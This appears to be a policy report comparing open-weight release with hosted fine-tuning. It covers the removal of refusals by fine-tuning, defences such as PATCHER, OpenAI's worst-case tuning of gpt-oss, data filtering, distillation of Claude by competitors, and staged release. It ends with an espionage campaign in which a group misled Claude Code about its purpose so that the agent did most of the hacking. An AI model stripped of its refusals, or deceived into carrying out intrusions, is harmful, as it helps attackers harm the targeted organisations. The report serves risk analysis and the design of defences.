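Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used one set of harmful examples and tested six of the 15 defences. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr if they had trained for longer. But their attack was simple, and they didn't adapt it to any particular defence, as a determined attacker could, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

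PATCHER, a newer method published in June 2026, wasn't in that test. It makes the rehearsed attack much longer (*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, 2026). This would normally take too much compute, because the developer would have to repeat the attack after every small improvement to the defence. PATCHER instead records how much the attack changed each weight and reuses those changes for hundreds of steps of defensive training. The model learns to give safe answers with and without these changes.

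The main test used a model with 1.5 billion weights. After harmful fine-tuning, the version protected by PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the prompts in one set, compared with 56.0% for the version with ordinary safety training. On two other sets, PATCHER cut the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% and from 58.6% to 26.5%. Ordinary safety training was the next best method on all three sets. The older special defences, including Vaccine, did worse than no special defence.

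PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attacker used more harmful examples or took them from a different source. In one case with a different source, the rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The main test used only 200 harmful examples, while Zloczower's team used 9,000, so their results aren't directly comparable. PATCHER also takes 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which is a modest increase if the protection lasts. So far, it looks like a real improvement against limited attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone who has the weights and plenty of time.

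Developers have also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after training. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this forgetting. The report calls the available protections for open-weight models "immature".

### How much is cost, and how much is detection?

Almost anyone who knows how can remove refusals with either model weights or fine-tuning access, so the difficulty of removing them explains very little of the difference between the two. Qi's team did it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. For open-weight models, Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough.

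Running an altered model can cost much more than altering it, and an attacker who uses a fine-tuning service often pays less to run it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs expensive chips, which the host supplies and charges for by the request. A fine-tuning service could therefore be the cheaper way to get a powerful model without refusals.

With public weights, only one person needs the skill to remove the refusals, because they can pass the altered model to people who couldn't have done it themselves. With a hosted service, the altered model stays on the host's machines and other people can use it only through the account that made it, so the host can shut them all out at once.

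Most of the remaining difference comes from detection and what the host does about it. How much that matters depends on the attacker.

A fine-tuning host's checks probably make the largest difference for unskilled people acting alone, even though skilled researchers can beat them. An unskilled person may upload an obviously harmful training file, which is the easiest kind to catch, and may give up after a warning. With public weights, the same person can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. If the copy is small enough to run on a home computer, neither money nor skill will be much of an obstacle.

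A fraud gang can pay for hardware and recover from a closed account, but it needs to send many messages over weeks or months, which gives the host many chances to notice. After each closure, the gang also loses time because it has to get a new identity and repeat the tuning. Detection doesn't have to be perfect, because it works here mainly by making fraud less profitable.

A government's hacking unit has the money and staff to run large models itself, so it would gain little from the low price of a hosted service. Using one would also expose its work to a company that might be in a rival country. With public weights, it can keep its targets and methods secret. That secrecy may matter more to it than removing the model's refusals, which it could probably do with either weights or fine-tuning access.

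Detection is least useful against someone who needs only a few answers, such as instructions for one step in making a weapon. If the host notices a week later, it can close the account and call the police, but it can't take the answers back. So the host has to block the first dangerous answer or not let the person fine-tune the model.

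## Can fine-tuning add dangerous abilities, and does that take the weights?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything. A model that is bad at finding flaws in software will still be bad at it once it stops refusing. A criminal who wants better help has to make the model more capable, by training it on relevant material or by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. Far fewer people can do this than can remove refusals, because it takes data, skill and computing power.

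| Requirement | Lone novice | Skilled group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Can collect public material but can't judge its quality | Can assemble and check data in a field it knows | Can pay experts or use its own secret research |
| Skill | Depends on an AI agent or on someone else's work | Has it or can hire it | Has it |
| Computing power | Can rent enough for a small model | Can rent enough for a large one, within its budget | Can build its own |

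For a small model, computing power is the smallest of these obstacles. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) spent about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips trying to teach models biology they had been kept from learning. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $100.

Good data costs much more. O'Brien's team used fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous documents, taken from a project whose data and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. The team thinks an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable help from experts. Money alone may not be enough for a novice, because someone who can't tell a correct laboratory procedure from a faulty one will train the model on both. Honest developers are short of data too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data a critical bottleneck for AI in biology and describes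 privately held datasets as an increasingly important way around it.

The skill requirement may weaken first. RAND, an American research institute, notes that specialised biological software generally takes expertise to use, but that agents built on language models may help people who lack that expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that such agents could make it easier to fine-tune a biological model on data its developers had left out for safety.

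A novice can also avoid all three requirements by downloading a model that someone else has already trained for the purpose.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

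They carried out two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first cut the model's refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero while largely preserving its general ability. The second was meant to make the model as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist tasks and on using a web browser. They compared the result with a no-refusal version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3).

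| Biology test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

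On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model outscored human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the expensive training seems to have added relatively little biological skill.

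Cybersecurity training helped even less. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on a separate professional-level set. The trained model did slightly better, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 did better still. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from the hacking itself. Letting the model try repeatedly would have helped, but Wallace's team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, and so many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system.

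Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability of the models people could download, but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss, or nearly so. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these results.

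### How much the test can support

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, and it chose the training data, most of the tests and the comparison models. In one outside check, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more biology tests with the company. On these tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. These results are a little less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, on which gpt-oss mostly trailed o3.

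The use of OpenAI's own training tools makes the result more convincing, since few attackers have anything as good. But the researchers admit that their datasets were small, and the cyber training included no real flaws still unknown to the software's makers. They also didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, though they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. The study is therefore close to a worst case for the attacker's skill, but probably not for data, since a state with its own weapons research could have much better material.

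They fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested the rival models as released, so their comparison was cautious and probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the others.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it should be below that level too. But OpenAI also made the judgement about o3, and both that judgement and the comparison between the models rely heavily on written tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such tests can be a poor guide to what novices achieve in a laboratory. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

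The conclusion about marginal risk holds only for the models available that summer, and nobody can undo the release in light of later evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from one website.

### What independent testers found in 2026

Open-weight models have since become much more capable. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI judged its overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more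 detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went further on cyber tasks a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute, included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

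A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed at long attacks mainly because its general abilities were weak, and OpenAI's specialised training hadn't fixed that. Kimi K3 completed a long attack without any malicious fine-tuning by the testers. The two models were tested in different simulations, but the results suggest that an attacker may gain more by waiting for the next open-weight model than by spending a million dollars to improve the current one.

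Neither test repeats OpenAI's study. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber tasks. By contrast, before OpenAI released its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, it let SecureBio test a version without refusals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Testing suited to open weights is rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

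### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A developer can make it harder to add dangerous abilities by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the original training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject as well as remove its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the data. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the main collection. A less filtered version used a second check late in training to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

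The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological threats, scoring no better than chance on one type of test. They did just as well on unrelated subjects. The threat questions were harmless stand-ins, and O'Brien's team discarded many of them because a model could guess the answers. In the original set, the longest answer was correct 46% of the time.

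The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards added later. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on discharge letters would therefore be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

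But the filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien's team gave them a passage containing the answer, the models did well on a set of 1,000 biology questions. A web search tool could supply such passages automatically. A safeguard designed to block the use of this information helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

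O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the passage and connect it with others.

These were small models that had not been trained for conversation, and a better attack might have recovered more. O'Brien's team also concedes that 300 million tokens isn't much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to get good data.

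OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. The remaining text probably still contained most of the important facts. Casper and colleagues think the details of filtering may explain why it works in some cases and not in others, but developers publish too little about what they removed for outsiders to compare their methods properly.

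Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge. A model that had never learned how people break into computers would be little help to someone trying to protect them.

### What happened with Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers deliberately left out of the training data any viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and other organisations tested whether this was an effective safeguard.

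*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The tests measured how well it could model viral sequences and predict both the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI describes the recovery in Evo 2 as partial and regards filtering as a way to slow misuse, which seems reasonable.

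Evo 2's developers excluded one group of viruses from its training data, but the model learned from a vast range of other genetic material, so it may have needed to learn relatively little to make up for the omission. O'Brien's team removed a much broader range of biology. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of filtering seems to last longer when it removes a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic.

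Someone who recovers a model's ability to predict something about a virus would still have to make the virus. NTI notes that a large gap remains between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory.

### What a hosted service could permit

Most of the training in these experiments doesn't require having the weights, because a host could run it for a customer and keep the finished model. The host would then have to decide which training to allow, and it could start by limiting the amount of data.

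The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* came from two passes through the same text, which was therefore about 150 million tokens long. At four characters per token, that is about 600 megabytes, slightly more than the 512 megabytes OpenAI accepted in June 2025. A limit of that size could obstruct an attempt to restore a whole field of knowledge, provided the host applied it to the total across a customer's training jobs instead of to each job separately. It would also restrict honest researchers with that much data.

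Limiting how much data a customer can supply does much less to stop them from training a model through practice, because the model produces most of the training material itself through its attempts. OpenAI's 264 hacking challenges, for example, would fit in a small file. A host could limit computing time too, but that would also affect people training models to write mathematical proofs.

Screening training data by subject is difficult because honest scientists want many of the same abilities as malicious users. Suppose a company developing gene therapies trains a model to choose viruses that can carry genes into cells and to diagnose failed experiments. Research on such viruses is one of the six subjects in the threat-related test O'Brien's team used, and troubleshooting is one of the skills OpenAI tried to improve in gpt-oss. The company's training file could be legitimate and still make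 the model more useful to someone planning harm. Wallace and colleagues warn that training for general science or cybersecurity could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

Existing tests of tuned models may miss a gain in dangerous abilities because they check for harmful answers. A model could become much better at virology and still pass because it refuses openly malicious requests. A host could also measure the model's ability in sensitive fields before and after training, but that alone wouldn't identify malicious customers. Suppose 1,000 customers each train a model on biology, two of them intend harm, and training raises the scores of nine in ten models. The test would flag about 900 customers, of whom at most two would intend harm.

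So the host would need to know who its customers are and why they want the training. Some biological tools are already available only through licences, restricted access or programmes for trusted users, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Similarly, a host could let a university laboratory fine-tune a model on virology after checking the institution, the project and the people who would use the model. It could then keep its filters and monitoring in place, adjusted to the project's needs.

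For some customers, a host might not have to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed model could lack sensitive knowledge by default and receive it from a database when a trusted user needs it. This would work because a filtered model can use information supplied in the prompt, which is also why filtering is weaker in open-weight models. The host can withdraw access to the database at any time without retraining the model, although customers could still supply their own documents.

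Vetting is much less useful if an unvetted customer can get the same ability elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to recreate some functions of restricted biological tools from public papers and open-source software. A skilled group that fails a host's checks but has the data could also train an open-weight model itself. A state with secret research to protect would probably not apply for access.

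## How does copying the weights differ from copying the behaviour?

A skilled group that trains an open-weight model for a harmful purpose can give the resulting files to anyone, and copying doesn't degrade them. A copy of a copy of gpt-oss-120b, for example, has exactly the weights OpenAI published, so its owner no longer needs OpenAI or the person who supplied it.

People who can only reach a model through an API can't copy its weights, but they can collect many of its answers and train another model to give similar ones, a technique known as distillation. The imitation has its own weights and may be worse than the original in ways its makers don't notice.

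### Copies that nobody can recall

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used the model through OpenAI, including people who didn't know about the problem.

OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models. (This isn't a count of people, since one company's servers may download the same files many times.) If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to hear about the correction and choose to switch. Removing the faulty version from Hugging Face would make it harder to find, and some casual misusers would probably give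 up looking, but it wouldn't affect the copies people had already downloaded.

Honest users also suffer from this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, warns that one flaw can spread widely when many products depend on a few open-weight models. Suppose the hospital's downloaded model turned out to have a fault that affected drug names. Someone at the hospital would have to see the announcement, download the new version, repeat the training on discharge letters and test the result. If a host ran the model instead, it could at least stop serving the faulty version that day.

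### One person's work, many people's model

Z.ai and Concordia AI sort the users of open-weight models into four groups, from ordinary people who run models others have made to organisations with resources like a developer's. They worry most about one group enabling another, for example when a professional team uploads a model without safeguards and ordinary users run it.

In the invented example, weight access let 20 misusers each do 3 extra points of harm, or 60 in total. Suppose only one of them knew how to alter the model. If nobody could share files, weight access would add 3 points. But people can share files, so the other 19 only need to know where to find the altered model and have a computer that can run it. The total could then return to 60.

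Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, so 2,000 altered ones would have been about 1% of the total. A more exact count might not help much in judging the danger, because some uploads may be the same altered model compressed to different sizes, and a single popular model could matter more than a thousand that nobody downloads.

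Volunteers can also combine their work. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers merged a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, and got a model that could do the task in that language. This could help speakers of small languages that no large company serves. But criminals could do the same, and Chan's team expected testers to struggle to keep up with the new variants. Testing a model properly for dangerous abilities can take outside experts a long time, and the variants' makers may be anonymous and unable to pay for it.

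Licences and websites offer only limited control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that Chinese military users adapted its models. When someone uploads an altered model, the new page may not repeat the original's restrictions. Hugging Face has rules for uploads, but Casper and colleagues note that websites like it can struggle to find and remove models that break them.

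Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another was derived from, and developers can hide identifying marks in the weights before release. A determined person can defeat both methods. Both still help researchers study how altered models spread, and might help identify the source of one after a crime, but they don't stop anyone from using a copy.

Someone who fine-tunes a closed model has no weights to post online. They could share their training data, but each recipient would need an account and would have to get the data past the host's checks again.

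### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is a standard and usually harmless technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the Nvidia team used it when it shrank Llama 3.1.

Suppose a company wants its model to be better at programming. It sends 100,000 programming tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, then use the grades for reinforcement learning. Either way, the company's model gets better at the kinds of task in the collection, but it learns little about how the stronger model would answer a medical question, or an unusual question that the company didn't think to include.

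The imitation can also be shallow. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers disagreed in 2023 about how much this kind of training achieved. Some reported drastic improvements in small models, while others found that the models mostly picked up the style of good answers without becoming much more accurate. Three years later, competitors appear to be putting a lot of effort into it, which suggests they think it works.

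### Anthropic's account of copying by competitors

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude against its terms of service. It said they had together generated more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

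Anthropic made larger accusations in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this time naming seven Chinese companies. Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas* gives the total as nearly 200 million exchanges. The September breakdown in this table comes from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). All the figures come from Anthropic.

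| Anthropic's report | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million, from May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 23 million, from May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
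| September 2026 | Z.ai | More than 3.4 million, in June and July |

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had seen the same users on their services. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accused. It has also consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba didn't immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns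 targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The US government has since backed the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. However, the advisory is weak support for any particular claim about who copied what, because some of its details are hard to believe. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although anyone can download that model and collect as many answers from it as they like.

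If Anthropic's figures are right, they also suggest a weakness in hosted access. Alibaba's exchanges came from about 3,500 accounts and averaged roughly 43,000 per account, compared with about 700 in the February campaigns. Anthropic eventually found and stopped the campaigns, but it couldn't take the answers back. A host's defences may still have some effect on what people copy. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Z.ai first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too hard to beat and turned to Opus 4.6.

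Nobody seems to know how much the copying helped. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't put a precise number on them. The accused companies also do their own research and train on other data, so measuring the contribution of Claude's answers would require training the same model with and without them. The companies that could do this have little reason to publish the result.

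### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This must be true of external safeguards such as filters and account checks, because they run on machines Anthropic controls. A distilled model could learn to refuse harmful requests if the copied answers included enough refusals, but a company that mostly wants help with programming has little reason to collect refusals.

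A company that copies a model's behaviour can still do its own safety training, so the imitation may have good safeguards or none. GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biology questions in CAISI's tests, which fits Anthropic's argument, but Z.ai could have made the same choices about safety training without copying anything.

A fraud gang would rarely have reason to distil a leading model, because it would need a decent model to start from, a large collection of answers and the computing power for training. At an invented price of one cent each, Alibaba's alleged exchanges would have cost about $1.5 million. A gang can download an open-weight model instead, and may still benefit from distillation that others have done. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights, so any abilities their models learned from a closed model could end up in files that anyone can copy exactly.

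Distillation weakens the case for keeping weights closed, though probably not by much. If it helps open-weight models catch up, a closed model's dangerous abilities will stay out of public reach for less time. But a competitor first has to collect the closed model's outputs and train on them, and its own model gains only some of the closed model's abilities. Publishing the weights would give everyone all of those abilities at once.

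### Does fine-tuning access make imitation easier?

Fine-tuning access seems to add little to prompting access for copying a model's behaviour. The February campaigns relied on prompts, and Anthropic didn't mention fine-tuning in its account of them. A competitor also wants answers from the best model available, but hosts have mostly offered fine-tuning of older or smaller models.

Fine-tuning access could help a competitor copy a model's behaviour in two ways. A customer who had removed the model's refusals could collect answers that the original would have withheld, and an imitation trained on them might contain more information about dangerous subjects. A service like Tinker could also show the probabilities behind each answer. In the earlier question about the capital of France, a competitor with prompting access might see only the answer "Paris". With the probabilities, it would also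 see that the model rated London half as likely as Paris, and it could train its own model on that too. A host can hide these figures from ordinary customers, and some hosts already show a few of them to people with only prompting access.

Someone with the weights can distil the model using its complete output probabilities and unlimited answers, without being monitored. But they already have the model, so their main reason to distil it is to make a smaller one.

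### Stolen weights

Someone could steal a closed model's weights and have an exact copy without either kind of legitimate access. The thief could be an employee or a government's hacking unit. If the thief published the weights, the result would be much like an open-weight release, except that the developer wouldn't have prepared the model for one. A government would more likely keep the weights secret, so the developer might never find out about the theft.

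A developer that sells fine-tuning through several cloud companies has to protect the model in more places. A developer comparing fine-tuning access with publishing the weights should therefore count some risk of theft against fine-tuning access. But theft isn't inevitable, and publishing would still make a difference if one government stole a copy, because the 20 misusers in the invented example couldn't get that copy.

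### What people gain from copies that last

Downloaded weights are permanent, which makes a dangerous model hard to deal with but also lets a researcher repeat an old experiment and a hospital rely on its copy. A host can cut people off for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. A hospital in Shanghai can't buy access to Claude from Anthropic, whatever its purpose, but it can keep using a model it has downloaded.

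Z.ai and Concordia AI add that defenders can adapt open-weight models to their own networks and run them there during a cyberattack, without depending on a few companies. A hospital could keep using such a model even if its internet connection failed. Z.ai and Concordia AI also point out that researchers with the weights can repeat an experiment on the finished model, but can't repeat its original training without the data and code.

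These benefits may last longer than some of the harms. Researchers were still using GPT-2 years after its release, while a scam that worked with an old model may stop working once banks and email companies adapt. But instructions for making a weapon don't go out of date so quickly, so if a model could supply them, its lasting harm could easily be larger than its lasting benefit.

### Hosting first and publishing later

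A developer that isn't sure about a model can host it for a while before publishing the weights. This is called staged release. It postpones some of the benefits, but the developer can still decide not to publish them if it finds a problem.

The invented example can show when the delay is worthwhile. An ordinary model was worth 90 points if the developer published the weights and 68 if the developer offered only fine-tuning. The more dangerous model was worth −10 points with published weights and 48 with only fine-tuning. Suppose these are yearly figures, people use the model for two years, and the developer doesn't know which kind it has.

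| Choice | If the model is ordinary | If it is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 180 | −20 |
| Host for three months, then publish only if it proves ordinary | 174.5 | 96 |

Waiting loses 5.5 points if the model is ordinary and gains 116 if it is dangerous. On these numbers, the developer should wait if it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 4.5%. This assumes that three months of hosting always reveals a dangerous model. If hosting revealed only half of them, the threshold would rise to about 8%, and if it revealed none, waiting would have no benefit.

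So the developer has to learn something during the hosted stage. Casper and colleagues mention fine-tuning access as one possible stage. They think a developer using it this way wouldn't normally restrict the training data, because the developer would want to see how people might misuse the model once they had the weights. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise harmful data.

This seems too optimistic. A gang that expects the weights in three months can wait for them, and someone planning a serious crime would still not want to leave a record with the host. Unscreened fine-tuning could also do harm in the meantime, though the developer could shut it down. A hosted stage is probably much better at revealing accidental faults, such as those in the GPT-4o update, than deliberate misuse, because ordinary users have no reason to hide the faults they find. The developer could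 pay skilled testers to look for deliberate misuse.

Even good testing can't show what people will do with the weights years later, when they have better training methods and other models to combine with this one. Delaying the release would also protect few people if a rival published a similar model in the meantime, which may happen.

Developers could also choose an option between hosting a model and publishing all of it. Casper and colleagues discuss putting part of the model on the user's computer and keeping the rest on a server. The model then has to use the server for every answer, which slows it down, and attackers can fairly easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Llama 3.1 405B is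 at least 4,000 times larger.

### Three zones for release decisions

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and Concordia AI propose sorting models into three zones before release. Developers can publish the weights of green-zone models with ordinary precautions, such as proper documentation. They should restrict yellow-zone models or release them in stages, for example by starting with vetted researchers or an API, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

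The developer chooses the zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope with the harm. The paper recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-equipped attacker could do with it after fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. It also recommends testing a model again after any major change.

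The framework gives no formula for combining the four considerations, and it allows for different developers reaching different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish could therefore put its own model in the green zone, and an outsider would find it hard to prove this wrong.

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the main example of staged release. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, citing the risk of misuse. It then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a company can delay an open-weight release without abandoning it. The framework doesn't report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result, so the benefit of the delay is less clear.

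Staged release is also hard to reconcile with the yellow zone, where the risks are supposed to be tolerable only with extra safeguards. In the last stage the developer publishes the weights, and vetting and monitoring by the host no longer protect anyone. The developer should publish only if the earlier stages have given it good reason to move the model into the green zone. Otherwise it should keep hosting the model, however long it has already waited. If it publishes and later decides that the model belonged in the red zone, the only remedy in the framework is for websites, other companies and the public to try to limit the damage.

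## Which kind of access have known misusers relied on?

The fraud gang and the 20 misusers are hypothetical, but companies, researchers and charities have described many real misusers. This table sorts some of the best-documented cases by the access the misusers needed.

| Case | Access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run through Claude, 2025 | Prompting | The host |
| WormGPT chatbot built on Grok, 2025 | Prompting | Outside researchers |
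| WormGPT chatbot built on Mixtral, 2024 | Weights or prompting | Outside researchers |
| Altered image models that depict real people | Weights | Researchers and journalists |
| AI-generated images of child sexual abuse | Mostly weights | A charity's analysts and the public |

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign on its own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

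People in the group chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in between. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source security software.

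All this required only prompting access. The group didn't need to train away Claude's refusals because it misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and alerted victims and the authorities. But the group had apparently already given other teams access to some victims' networks, which the bans couldn't undo. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

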